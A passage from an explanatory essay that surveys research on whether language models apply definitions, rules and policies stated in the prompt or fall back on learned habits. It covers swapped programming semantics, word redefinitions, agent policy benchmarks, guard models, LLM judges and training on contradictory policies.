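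Someone could still hold a weaker version of this view, in which a model learns statistical patterns at every level, including very abstract ones such as "apply the definitions above to the sentence below", and uses them to produce its answer. Zimmerman and colleagues accept that almost everything in their study counts as pattern matching if patterns can be that abstract. But the weaker version gives up much of what made the comparison with parrots interesting, since we wouldn't expect a parrot to apply a new grammar from a description.

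The study is strong evidence against the view that models only recombine familiar phrases. It doesn't address Bender and Koller's objection about reference, because a correct translation into digits doesn't show that a model has connected "cat" with cats.

### The English that remains

None of these tests removes ordinary language completely. The statute about rolangs keeps "means", "any" and "or", and the question about Alexis is in English. The olympiad puzzles keep their English translations, people's names and some recognisable loanwords. In Yang's test, someone still has to "open" a box, whatever the box is called. Thimmaiah and colleagues replaced programming operators with characters from an ancient script, but a model still had to read the rules that defined them.

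An experimenter could go further and replace "or" with "blorp". She would have to explain that "A blorp B" holds if at least one of A and B does, and this explanation uses "if" and "at least one". If she replaced those words too, she would need another explanation. If she replaced every word and explained none, the model would be like Harnad's learner, who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. So some part of the rule has to be in a language the model can already use, much as the man in Searle's room has to be able to read his English rule book.

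For this reason, a wrong answer may come from the English part of a test. GPT-3's accuracy fell from 77 to 52 per cent when only the phrasing of the question changed, not the rolangs. A right answer also depends on what the model learned about English in training, to a degree that varies from test to test.

Apart from its invented terms, the statute consists mostly of logical words, which even Harnad exempts from grounding. No one has any experience of a portle, so a person, like a machine, has to answer the question about Alexis by following the definitions. The statute is therefore a fair test of formal competence, but it can't reveal any advantage a person has from knowing the world.

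The language of digits leaves much more for the reader to infer. Its prompt states that an exclamation mark shows a positive emotion and a hash sign a negative one, but not that happiness is positive, so a model has to supply that fact itself to translate "happy" correctly. A program that only substituted symbols according to the prompt couldn't translate the word unless someone had also given it a list of positive and negative emotions. Qwen's correct translations therefore show some command of the inferential role of "happy", which it must have learned from sentences people wrote. Harnad would call that borrowed meaning, and the test couldn't show that he was wrong.

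## Rules that give familiar words new meanings

A model has almost no learned associations with an invented word such as "rolang" that could conflict with a new definition. But if a rule redefines "refuse" to mean "approve", the model has to override what it has learned about "refuse" from an enormous amount of text.

Two studies from 2023 tested whether language models can follow rules that give familiar words or symbols new meanings. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google put examples with flipped labels in the prompt, so that favourable reviews were labelled "negative" and hostile ones "positive". Small models mostly kept using the usual labels for new cases, while larger ones could learn the reversal. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed an assumption behind familiar tasks. In base nine, for example, 45 + 36 is 82 rather than 81, because a column carries over at nine instead of ten. GPT-4 could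 do some of these altered tasks, but it consistently did worse on them than on the ordinary versions, which suggests that part of its skill was tied to the versions it had seen most often.

When labels are flipped, the model has to infer their new meanings from examples. In base nine, it has to work out how changing the base affects the rest of arithmetic. A fairer test of rule-following would state every rule in full.

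### Running a program by changed rules

Thimmaiah and colleagues built such a test, PLSemanticsBench. They used programming because a programming language can have a complete set of written rules, and an experimenter can change what a symbol does without changing how it looks. The programs are written in a small C-like language. The prompt contains the language's grammar, the rules for executing it and a worked example, and the model must give the final value of every variable.

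The rule for addition is:

If v₃ = v₁ + v₂, then ⟨v₁ + v₂, σ⟩ → v₃

σ stands for the program's state, which records the current value of each variable, and the arrow means "becomes". Once both sides of a sum are numbers, the rule replaces the sum with its total. Other rules look up a variable, store a new value or choose between two branches. Executing a program means applying these rules one after another until nothing is left to do.

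Take this tiny program:

```
n = 6;
if (n < 10) { n = (n + 2); } else { n = (n - 1); };
```

Under the standard rules, 6 is less than 10, so the program takes the first branch, adds 2 and ends with n = 8.

The swapped rules exchange the meanings of "+" and "-", of "<" and ">", and of several other pairs. The text of the program is the same, but "<" now means "greater than". Since 6 is not greater than 10, the program takes the second branch. That branch uses "-", which now means add, so the program ends with n = 7. Someone who remembers the new meaning of "<" but forgets that of "-" gets 5, and someone who remembers the new meaning of "-" but forgets that of "<" gets 4.

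The obfuscated rules replace the operators and keywords with unfamiliar characters. The condition might become "n ◇ 10" and the sum "n ★ 2", and the rules would define ◇ as "less than" and ★ as "add". The program does what it originally did, so n is 8 again.

Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in two notations. The addition rule above is in small-step notation, which breaks execution into the smallest possible steps. The other notation, called K, covers more in each step. These are some of the results with K, for 162 short programs adapted from human-written code:

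| Model | No rules supplied | Standard rules | Swapped | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Llama 70B | 80% | 88% | 2% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning step by step | 75% | 75% | 3% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, answering directly | 32% | 29% | 4% | 12% |

The distilled Llama is a version of Meta's model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its R1. All the models in the table date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models have since succeeded them.

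The scores with standard rules show very little about rule-following, because most of the models do nearly as well, or better, without the rules. They can already use "+" in the usual way. Only the changed versions show whether supplying the rules makes a difference.

Trouble reading the formal notation can't explain most of these failures, because nearly all the models could match the rules to English descriptions, even when the rules were swapped or obfuscated. The two exceptions were GPT-4o-mini and a small Qwen model, whose accuracy fell to between 80 and 90 per cent when choosing among small-step rules. They mostly confused closely related rules. So the distilled Llama could recognise a rule under which "+" subtracts, but it almost never got the right result when it had to run a program using such rules.

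### Why swapping usually does more damage

Reading a swapped program in the familiar way leads to a specific wrong answer, whereas an obfuscated program has no familiar reading that conflicts with the rules. Guessing from habit can even help with an obfuscated program, because a loop that looks like it adds up a list probably does, even if its symbols are strange.

One would expect a score like the distilled Llama's 2 per cent from a model that runs the programs competently but uses the ordinary operators. A confused model would probably have done badly on the obfuscated programs too, but this one got 58 per cent of them right. To confirm the explanation, one would have to check whether its wrong answers match the results the ordinary operators give. In the tiny program, an answer of 8 would suggest that the model used the ordinary operators out of habit, while 4 or 5 would suggest that it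 tried to apply the new rules and made a mistake.

The results for step-by-step reasoning fit the same explanation. Writing out its reasoning raised Llama 3.3's score from 29 to 75 per cent on standard programs and from 12 to 56 per cent on obfuscated ones, but on swapped programs the score went from 4 to 3 per cent. Working in steps helps a model keep track of its variables, but it just leads the model to the wrong answer more reliably if the model reads "+" as addition at every step.

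The way the rules are written also seems to matter. QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, got 71 per cent of the swapped programs right with the K rules but only 7 per cent with the small-step rules. Before the swap, it scored 98 per cent with both notations. The small-step notation may be confusing because a swapped rule uses the same signs in two senses. The rule for "+" would begin "If v₃ = v₁ − v₂", where the minus sign has its ordinary meaning, although a minus sign in the program now means add. The K notation marks the ordinary operation separately, as "+Int". But this can't be the whole explanation, because o3-mini did better with the small-step rules, scoring 63 per cent with them and 41 per cent with the K rules.

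Gemini 2.5 Pro is the exception. With the K rules, it lost 3 percentage points from swapping and 6 from obfuscation. Swapped programs may be easier for a model that can set aside the usual meanings, since their symbols are familiar and only a few pairs have changed places. Obfuscated programs use more tokens, and the model has to look up every operator. On the short programs, Gemini behaved almost exactly like the imaginary executor at the refund desk, applying whatever definitions it received.

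### Longer programs and complete records

Gemini did less well on harder programs. Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested programs translated from C++ by a language model (median length 106 lines) and programs randomly generated by software (median length 794 lines). The results below are again for the K rules.

| Model | Programs | Standard | Swapped | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Translated | 94% | 85% | 91% |
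| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Randomly generated | 69% | 26% | 49% |
| GPT-5-mini | Translated | 96% | 76% | 86% |
| GPT-5-mini | Randomly generated | 51% | 14% | 23% |
| QwQ 32B | Translated | 83% | 31% | 61% |
| QwQ 32B | Randomly generated | 16% | 0% | 3% |

On the random programs, swapping lowered Gemini's score by 43 points, and obfuscation lowered it by only 20. The operators' usual meanings therefore still affected the model. It could override them in a short program, but much less often in a long, deeply nested one. The number of steps can't explain this, because the median is 190 for the random programs and 180 for the translated ones. But the random programs have far more text and contain many branches that never run. Similarly, a driver who has just moved to England may keep left without trouble on an empty road but drift to the right at a complicated junction.

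The most demanding task was to list every rule the program used, in order, and the state after each step. Only four models produced a completely correct record, even for the short programs. Gemini got 25 per cent of these programs right in K notation under all three sets of rules. When the rules were written in small-step form, it got 32 per cent right under the standard set and 35 per cent under each changed set. GPT-5-mini got between 14 and 20 per cent right.

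So Gemini nearly always found the right final values but usually couldn't give a correct account of how the rules produce them. This resembles the addition experiment in which Qwen3-32B gave correct sums with faulty working, but it is weaker evidence that the model ignored the procedure. A single wrong rule number makes a record count as wrong, and someone who runs a program correctly may still misnumber a rule. Changing the rules made little difference to these scores, so the main obstacle was probably how long and exact the record had to be, rather than the familiar meanings.

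When the task was only to name the rules for a single statement, Gemini scored between 90 and 99 per cent across the versions. Swapping lowered most models' scores much less on this task than on final values. One reason may be that a model can often find the rule for "+" by looking for the one that contains "+", without doing the subtraction that rule now prescribes.

### A test in which old habits still pay

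In a follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) gave models a less demanding task. A model had to say whether a program would run or stop with an error and, if it stopped, which rule it broke. They took 491 valid programs and made five faulty copies of each. One divides by zero, one takes a remainder after division by zero, and one uses an undeclared variable. The other two use "break" or "continue" outside a loop, where they are not allowed.

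This time obfuscation usually hurt performance more than swapping did. Across the open models in the study, the median loss on human-written programs was 32 points for obfuscation and 19 for swapping. The new symbols were single tokens, so longer programs can't explain the difference. Two of the three strongest models, a distilled DeepSeek model and Ministral 3 14B, still did worse with swapping.

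The reversal makes sense given which errors depend on the swapped symbols. Swapping leaves "break", "continue", the remainder sign and the declaration of variables unchanged. Among the five errors, only division by zero involves an operator whose meaning has changed, because "/" has traded places with "*". A model that ignored the new rules could therefore be right about five of the six kinds of program, or roughly 83 per cent. The three strongest models scored between 71 and 81 per cent on swapped programs, which is no evidence that they followed the new rules. Accuracy did fall on division by zero, where the new rules matter most. Obfuscation, by contrast, hides the words "break" and "continue", and errors that depend on those words became especially hard to identify.

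So neither kind of change is harder in general. The effect of a familiar meaning depends on whether it leads to the right answer in the task, as it did with the renamed actions in Blocksworld.

Marinov and colleagues also examined some of the shortest programs that models got wrong. In a five-line program, the distilled DeepSeek model correctly identified the error, a remainder after division by zero, but the test marked its answer wrong because it cited rule 24 instead of rule 23. On human-written programs, a more common mistake was to declare a faulty program valid.

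### One sentence that reverses a redefinition

In the program tests, the prompt gives a complete set of definitions and nothing that casts doubt on them. Ordinary text is less likely to meet both conditions. In a study of lexical redefinition, Goworek and Dubossarsky told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, to interpret one word as another and then asked it to complete a sentence. They combined 30 words into 870 ordered pairs and recorded the probability the model assigned to each word in a pair.

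At first the redefinition worked. For example, a prompt might say that "letter" should be interpreted as "mouse" and then begin a sentence "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over all the pairs, the probability of the redefined word (here "letter") rose from 0 to 59 per cent, while the probability of the ordinary word (here "mouse") fell from 18 to 2 per cent.

Goworek and Dubossarsky then put one more sentence between the instruction and the sentence to be completed, without saying what it was for. Its effect depended on how it related to the redefinition:

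| Redefinition | Added sentence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "letter" means mouse | "The letter eats crumbs" | Almost none |
| "letter" means mouse | "The mouse eats crumbs" | Reversed: "mouse" becomes the likelier word |
| "mouse" means letter | "The letter eats crumbs" | Reversed: "letter" becomes the likelier word |
| "mouse" means letter | "The mouse eats crumbs" | Weakened but not reversed |

Without a redefinition, the same sentences had very little effect. The model was responding to the combination of the two.

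A program that substituted one word for another would give the same answer with or without the added sentence, so the model was not applying the redefinition as a fixed rule. But its answer was still consistent with the instruction. Interpreting "letter" as "mouse" doesn't change what "mouse" means, so a cat can chase a letter or a mouse, and both words describe the same animal. "The mouse eats crumbs" shows that the ordinary word is still in use, so the model can choose "mouse" without breaking the rule.

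The other reversal is harder to defend. If "mouse" means letter, "The letter eats crumbs" is a strange sentence, and a thoughtful reader might conclude that the writer had stated the redefinition backwards. But in both reversals, the winning word also appeared in the added sentence, so the model may partly have been repeating a word it had just seen. Goworek and Dubossarsky accept that their experiment can't separate these explanations. They tried four other wordings on a smaller set of pairs, including one that applied the redefinition "for the rest of this conversation", and found the same general pattern. This makes it less likely that the model treated the redefinition as expired.

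Whether such flexibility is a fault depends on who wrote the later sentence. Suppose a shop's policy defines "new" as bought within the last 30 days, and in June a customer writes, "I bought these new shoes in March." She is using the word normally, and a clerk would understand her, but she can't change the policy. In the experiment, nothing indicated that the redefinition had more authority than the sentence after it. A model that let the customer's message override the policy's definition would fail to follow the shop's rule, even if its interpretation would be reasonable between friends.

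### Instructions against examples and habits

Repeated examples that contradict an instruction test it more strongly than one sentence does. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) wrote conversations in which a user asks the model to answer every question with "USA", but the model's earlier replies are all "EU". The researchers wrote between 1 and 50 of these replies, then let the model answer a new question itself. The words keep their ordinary meanings, so the conflict is between the instruction and the model's apparent earlier behavior.

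The 13 models differed widely. Averaged over five such instructions and all conversation lengths, Llama 3.3 70B gave the required answer 99 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 did so 49 per cent of the time, and Qwen3 235B 1 per cent. The models' scores on a difficult science test didn't predict these results.

The models' behavior could again be partly sensible, since a user who sees "EU" fifty times and never complains may no longer want "USA". But two of Camassa and Shiller's findings count against this as the full explanation.

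The form of the answers affected how often models followed instructions. When the task was, for example, to translate into Russian after a series of translations into French, they did so 43 per cent of the time on average, compared with 27 per cent for fixed answers. Camassa and Shiller then had three of the models classify each question as "science" or "humanities", which required reading the question but replying with a single word. Adherence was about as low as with the fixed answers. When the models instead had to write a few sentences about a set topic and could ignore the question, adherence was at least as high as for the translation-like tasks. Variety in the earlier replies therefore explained the improvement. A mechanism that copies repeated text would be influenced more by fifty identical words than by fifty different sentences, whereas a reader working out what the user wanted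 would have no obvious reason to be.

Claude Opus 4.6's compliance also depended on what it was told to say. It followed the instruction 87 per cent of the time when the required sentence was true or in keeping with its training, such as "The earth is round" or "I love being helpful", but 6 per cent of the time when the required and competing sentences were swapped. The instruction was equally clear in both cases. Llama 3.3 followed both kinds of instruction almost equally often.

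Reasoning before answering helped a great deal. GPT-5.2 rose from 17 to 64 per cent on fixed answers and from 57 to 92 per cent on the more varied tasks, while Hermes-4 70B rose from 2 to 68 per cent on fixed answers. But sometimes Hermes's reasoning concluded that it should follow the instruction, and it still gave the competing answer. This is a clearer failure than any in the experiment with "letter" and "mouse", because the model had already reached the right interpretation.

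Camassa and Shiller also asked the models to predict which answer they would give. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction about 14 per cent of the time, but it did so in 93 per cent of these trials. A model's prediction of which rule it will follow can therefore be badly wrong, even when it nearly always follows the instruction.

Some habits come from training and need no examples in the prompt. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 requests, half in English and half in Chinese, that go against what developers usually train models to do. One is for ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs, and another is for three sentences with one, two and three typos respectively. A third is to answer ten easy questions, getting exactly five right.

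The best model, o3 on its high reasoning setting, scored about 76 per cent in both languages. Reasoning again made a large difference. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54 per cent in English and 71 per cent in Chinese, against 40 and 43 per cent for the non-reasoning version. The non-reasoning version ranked fifth among the models on an ordinary test of instruction-following but fifteenth on this one. Following ordinary instructions correctly is therefore weak evidence that a model is responding to them, since habit often produces the same result.

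The overall score does not distinguish literal obedience from good judgement. In one category, the questions themselves are faulty. One says that a factory's two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day and asks how many they make in 20 days, but the options are 1516, 1517, 1518 and 1519, and the correct total is 1520. A model passes if it points out the mistake instead of picking an option. Claude 4 Opus passed only 30 per cent of these questions in English but 90 per cent of those that required deliberate errors. A model may thus be good at carrying out an odd instruction and poor at noticing that an instruction needs correction, or the other way round.

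### Training models to read the definitions

If familiar labels lead models to ignore definitions, a developer could train them on tasks where the labels are useless without the definitions. Agrawal and Ganapathy (2026) did this in *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding*, using models that take recorded speech as input. The models had to sort recordings into categories, such as kinds of customer requests to a bank. The prompt gave each category a label and a definition in ordinary English.

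In standard training, labels keep their usual meanings, so a model can learn to recognise the label and ignore the definition. Agrawal and Ganapathy compared this with replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols and with shuffling the real labels. After shuffling, a label for balance enquiries might appear beside the definition of a request to block a card. They made a new random assignment for each training example, so only the definition reliably showed what a label or symbol meant.

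They then tested one of the models, Audio Flamingo 3, on tasks it had not trained on, including requests in French and Korean and emotions in singing. The scores run from 0 to 1 and give every category equal weight:

| Training | Ordinary labels | Labels with exchanged definitions | Share of performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.630 | 0.105 | 17% |
| Standard | 0.772 | 0.165 | 21% |
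| Arbitrary symbols | 0.766 | 0.522 | 68% |
| Exchanged labels | 0.780 | 0.784 | 100% |

The models with standard and exchanged-label training did almost equally well on ordinary labels, so an evaluation that never changed the definitions would not have shown the difference. The training changed only part of the model and left its basic design alone, so that design did not make the failure to read definitions unavoidable.

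The improvement depended on drawing a new assignment of symbols each time. When Agrawal and Ganapathy kept one arbitrary symbol for each category throughout training, the model scored 0.426 on new tasks with symbols for labels, slightly below the 0.449 it scored after standard training. With changing symbols it scored 0.663. A fixed symbol soon becomes another familiar label that the model can memorise. Lake and Baroni had given each practice task a new grammar for much the same reason.

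The 100 per cent result is weaker evidence than it seems because the test used the same kind of exchange as the training. When the labels were arbitrary symbols, the model trained on exchanged labels kept only 68 per cent of its ordinary performance, while the model trained on symbols kept 87 per cent. Each model did best with the kind of relabelling it was trained on. The model trained on symbols was also sensitive to wording. Its score on new tasks fell from 0.663 to 0.571 when the definitions were paraphrased, although a reader who relied only on their meaning should have done equally well.

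Even so, the improvement carried over to new categories and languages, so the models had learned more than a new set of labels. A developer could try the same approach with policies that contradict one another, so that a model practices applying whichever policy it is given. That would be harder than this task, in which a model only had to match each recording to a definition, not keep applying a changed rule over many steps.

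## When the text of a policy changes

Many companies already use language models to apply written policies, whether to moderate posts, grade answers against a list of criteria, or work as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. An experimenter can test whether a model applies the policy in the prompt or a version it already had by changing the policy and keeping the post, answer or task the same, as with the lower limit in the refund example.

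### Why ordinary accuracy cannot tell

As with ordinary instructions, a correct verdict is weak evidence that a model has read the policy, because most policies contain roughly what one would expect. If the model's prior (its expectations from training) gives the same verdict as the policy on 95 of every 100 posts, the model can ignore the policy and still be right 95 per cent of the time.

Stable verdicts don't prove that a model ignores the text, either. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models increasingly detailed versions of the social network Bluesky's policy. As they added detail, 95 to 96 per cent of each model's verdicts stayed the same. But the underlying policy hadn't changed, and most posts are harmless. Human reviewers judged only 2.7 per cent of a random sample of 1,000 posts unsafe, so a few changed verdicts can matter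 a great deal. The added detail roughly halved how often the models flagged posts, which brought them closer to the reviewers.

### Taking an agent's policy away

The bluntest test is to remove the whole policy. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) did this in *τ-bench*, where agents help simulated customers of a shop or an airline. An agent succeeds if it leaves the company's database in the one correct state and gives the customer the information they need. Without the policy, GPT-4o's success rate fell only from 61.2 to 56.8 per cent on the shop's tasks, but from 33.2 to 10.8 per cent on the airline's. The airline had rules that would be hard to guess, such as baggage allowances that vary with membership tier and cabin class. Yao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mostly handled the shop's requests by common sense and made limited use of the policy.

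The drop in the shop may also have been small because the software itself enforced some of the rules. For example, it rejected an exchange if the order had not arrived yet, so it could stop an agent from breaking a rule the agent had never seen. The score also misses some violations. If an agent processes a return without asking the customer to confirm, it breaks the policy, but the database may still end up correct.

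Newer studies also replace rules. *ICLWorld* (2026) reports that without the relevant rule, three models succeeded on only a few computer tasks and no robot tasks. In the few successes, a plausible guess happened to match the rule. For example, all three models merged conflicting records by keeping the newer value, because a file of timestamps suggested it. In the puzzle game 2048, models did far better with rules to maximise the score or the merged tiles than with a rule to keep the largest tile in a corner. The corner rule may just be harder to carry out, but that doesn't explain the results of another task, in which models had to label the difficulty of problems. They followed rules based on the number of examples on the screen more often than a rule based on whether the problem's ID was odd or even. Checking whether a number is odd is no harder than counting examples, but nothing on the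 screen suggests doing it.

Adding a single policy can make a large difference to how often a model succeeds. *FIRE* (2026) compares two models, Sol and Luna, with and without one operating policy on seven tasks, with three attempts at each. With the policy, Sol's successes rose from 7 to 19 out of 21, and Luna's from 11 to 19. The number of attempts showing the behaviour that the policy targets rose from 5 to 20 for Sol and from 8 to 16 for Luna. At least three of Luna's successes with the policy therefore came without that behaviour, so counting only successes would have overstated how often Luna behaved as the policy required.

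Other improvements are harder to interpret. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), an agent's success rate on 26 tasks rose from 46.2 per cent with no policies to 71.8 per cent with two and 78.2 per cent with five. But one of the policies warned the agent about unreliable tools, which would help any competent agent, so the improvement is weak evidence that the agent would follow a rule that went against its expectations. More text doesn't always help. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a more detailed policy document lowered the success of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini when they already had the correct sequence of actions.

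An agent can also behave as a rule requires when the rule's text is missing. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes an agent trained to use only the access rights a task needs. It completed 97.63 per cent of tasks safely, both with the wording about access rights in its prompt and after the researchers deleted it. The untrained agent's rate barely changed, falling from 61.65 to 60.92 per cent. The trained agent's result means that training had put the rule in its weights. This is an advantage for developers, since the safe behaviour doesn't depend on the prompt. But deleting the wording doesn't show whether the agent would respond to a prompt with a different rule about access.

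### Removing only the broken rule

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested a smaller change on guard models, which check conversations for violations of a policy. They took conversations that broke at least one rule on a list and deleted only the broken rules, so that the correct verdict changed from "unsafe" to "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched its verdict in 64 per cent of cases, and in 82 per cent when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, did so in only 36 per cent.

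When Li and colleagues removed the whole list, all three mostly answered "safe", so DynaGuard's answers did depend on the prompt. It seems to have responded to whether there was a list of rules, but too little to which rules were on it.

The 64 per cent for Qwen3-4B probably overstates how well it responds to a deleted rule. It missed most violations even with the full policy, and a model that called everything safe would give the correct verdict after every deletion. Its F1 score on that policy, which is high only if a model finds most violations and raises few false alarms, was 26.9 out of 100. The comparison between DynaGuard and Qwen3-4B with reasoning is fairer, because their F1 scores with the full policy were similar, at 56.6 and 55.1. They still differed greatly once the broken rule was deleted.

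Li and colleagues also shuffled the lists of rules, which doesn't change what a policy requires. On a second set of conversations, the accuracy of DynaGuard, the specialist model, fell from 81.7 to 74.2 per cent, while Qwen3-4B with reasoning went from 77.3 to 77.7. DynaGuard was the most accurate of the models they tested when the rules were in their original order, but not when the rules were shuffled.

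They infer that specialised training had eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained the model on 40,000 examples with a wide variety of policies, plus 40,000 from older safety datasets with fixed categories of harm. However, they generated each of the new conversations for a particular policy, so the model had little practice with one conversation under two policies that require opposite verdicts. From conversations in which a user keeps pressing an assistant to break its rules, a model may learn to recognise trouble without checking what the rules are. This would explain the result, but to show that training eroded an ability, researchers would have to test the same model before and after training. Qwen3-4B is half DynaGuard's size, so it is not the model DynaGuard was trained from.

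The evidence that training on fixed categories does harm is stronger. On the random Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues found that Llama Guard, a specialised safety model, had an F1 score of 14, while the general model it was built from scored 44. Giving Llama Guard the full policy did not close the gap. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) labelled the same images under five policies, from one that permits almost everything to one that forbids a kiss. Guards trained on a single policy did much worse on unfamiliar ones, and often lost some of their basic ability to follow instructions. Together with DynaGuard's results, this suggests that training on a single policy works poorly, and that training on a large variety of policies may not be enough to fix the problem.

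A guard can also reach the right verdict by applying the wrong rule. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on records of agents' actions, including sets in which the record stayed the same while a permission, threshold or exception changed. For example, an agent that tries and fails to delete a file breaks a rule against attempting deletions but not a rule against completing them. GPT-5.2 gave the right overall verdict 76.1 per cent of the time but identified exactly which rules were broken only 52.7 per cent of the time. DynaGuard-8B got 64.1 per cent of the verdicts right, down from 80.1 per cent on its developers' own test. The new test also involves tools, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the changed policies alone. Feng and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter guard also did better on its own developers' test, with 89.5 per cent there and 76.8 per cent on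 DynaGuard's.

### One image under opposed policies

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which nearly every image is acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others. A policy for medical education might allow a nude image that a policy for a family website would block. The test has 265 images and 28 policies, and each prompt combines seven policies, one for each type of risk.

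Their paired score considers the same image and type of risk under two sets of policies that require opposite verdicts. A model gets credit only if it is right both times. The score is the average share of such pairs that it gets right, on a scale of 0 to 100. These are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
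| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner, a specialised guard, shows that an ordinary score can mislead. Its F1 of 59.2 is higher than GPT-5.4's, but its paired score is only 3.2, which means it hardly ever handled both sides of a pair correctly. If half of the cases are violations, a guard that blocked every image would have an F1 of about 67 and a paired score of zero. Tossing a coin would give the right yes-or-no verdict on both sides about a quarter of the time, so a score of 3.2 suggests that GuardReasoner nearly always gave an image the same verdict regardless of the policy.

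The three models from large AI companies, all of which now have successors, responded to the policies much more often, but none got much more than half of the pairs right. Reasoning helped here too, raising the paired score of the open model Qwen3.5-35B from 18.6 to 29.8.

A perfect score isn't a realistic standard, since Song and colleagues found that people gave the expected verdict 88 to 90 per cent of the time. They don't report how often people got both verdicts in a pair right, but if mistakes on the two were independent, it would be about 79 per cent of the time. PolicyShiftGuard, the guard that Song and colleagues trained for this task, scores not far below that.

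### Reversed grading criteria

Developers often use one language model, called a judge, to grade another's answers against written criteria. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether the judge's verdict depends on the criterion. They took 1,000 medical conversations with answers written by the models Gemma and Llama, along with criteria written by clinicians, and had another model, Mistral-7B, reverse each criterion. If the original required an answer to name a dose, for example, the reversed version might require it not to. The answers stayed the same, so each verdict should have switched between pass and fail.

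The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in only 16.8 per cent of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2 per cent for Llama's, whereas random verdicts would have changed about half the time. Qwen2.5-7B must therefore have had a strong tendency to repeat its verdict.

The judge also often failed to respond to changes in the answers, so the result doesn't show that it was ignoring the criteria in particular. When Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion the same and compared an answer written to meet it with one written to violate it, the judge changed its verdict in only 37.7 per cent of 493 pairs. In a separate experiment, a simple classifier given only the criterion predicted the judge's verdict better than chance. This could be partly because some criteria are harder to meet than others, but it also fits a judge that relies on how a criterion sounds.

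Some of the reversals may also have been faulty. For example, "advises the patient to see a doctor today" could be reversed to "advises the patient not to see a doctor today". An answer that doesn't mention doctors fails both criteria, so the judge's verdict should stay the same. Bagaria and colleagues checked the reversals by hand, but they acknowledge that flawed wording may remain a problem in tests of this kind. They also tested only one judge, a small model from 2024, so their figures are a reason for caution about automated grading with small models rather than an estimate of how current large models would do.

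### Training on policies that contradict one another

If a model can succeed in training by relying on its prior, it has little reason to learn to read the policy. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, tried to remove that shortcut. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on policies that give different verdicts on the same posts, much as the speech experiment with exchanged labels made each label useless without its definition. They built the training data in five steps:

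1. They wrote a policy for an area such as hate speech, with a definition, a list of what violates it, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples.
2. They had a language model reword the policy without changing its meaning, and used an automated tool to label posts under both versions. People looked only at the posts on which the labels differed, since these pointed to unclear wording.
3. They revised the policy and repeated the process until the two versions produced nearly the same labels, with an F1 above 0.9.
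4. They wrote four further versions, ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some areas they also made smaller changes, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups.
5. They labelled the posts again under each version and trained the model on combinations of a policy, a post and the correct label.

A post that insults people for their profession might violate one version of a hate speech policy and not another. A model that applied the same idea of hate speech to both versions would get one of them wrong, however sensible that idea was. Chakrabarti and colleagues required a policy to be clear but not necessarily wise.

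They then tested the model on posts and versions of policies that they had kept out of training. The scores are F1 on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Area | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 |
| Hate speech, outside test | 84 | 84 |
| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 |

CoPE matched or beat a much larger model in every row, though GPT-4o dates from 2024. The lead authors work at Zentropi, which developed CoPE, and they prepared the data for most of the tests. On the outside test, two guards with fixed categories scored 83 and 82, almost as well as CoPE, so reading the policy hardly improves a model's score there. Chakrabarti and colleagues also report no paired score and no version of the model trained without the contradictions. Their results show that CoPE labels well, but not how much of that comes from the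 contradictory policies.

Song and colleagues come closer to answering that. They first trained their guard on policies in varying order and with varying labels, and then on pairs in which the same image is allowed under one policy and blocked under another. In the second stage, they added a penalty for failing to separate the two:

penalty = max(0, m − (s₁ − s₂))

Here s₁ is how strongly the model leans towards "violation" under the policy that blocks the image, s₂ is the same under the policy that allows it, and m is the required gap. If m is 1 and the model gives 3 and 2.5, the gap is only 0.5 and the penalty is the remaining 0.5. Raising both scores equally doesn't reduce the penalty, so the model has to respond to the difference between the policies.

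After the first stage, the larger of the two models had an average F1 of 72.9. Further training on the pairs lowered it to 59.2 without the penalty and raised it to 76.9 with the penalty. In this case, the contradictory examples helped only when the model was made to compare them. In the second stage, the paired score rose from 57.5 to 70.4 on new policies but fell from 83.1 to 73.8 on familiar kinds of policy.

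### Interpretation or a better formal procedure?

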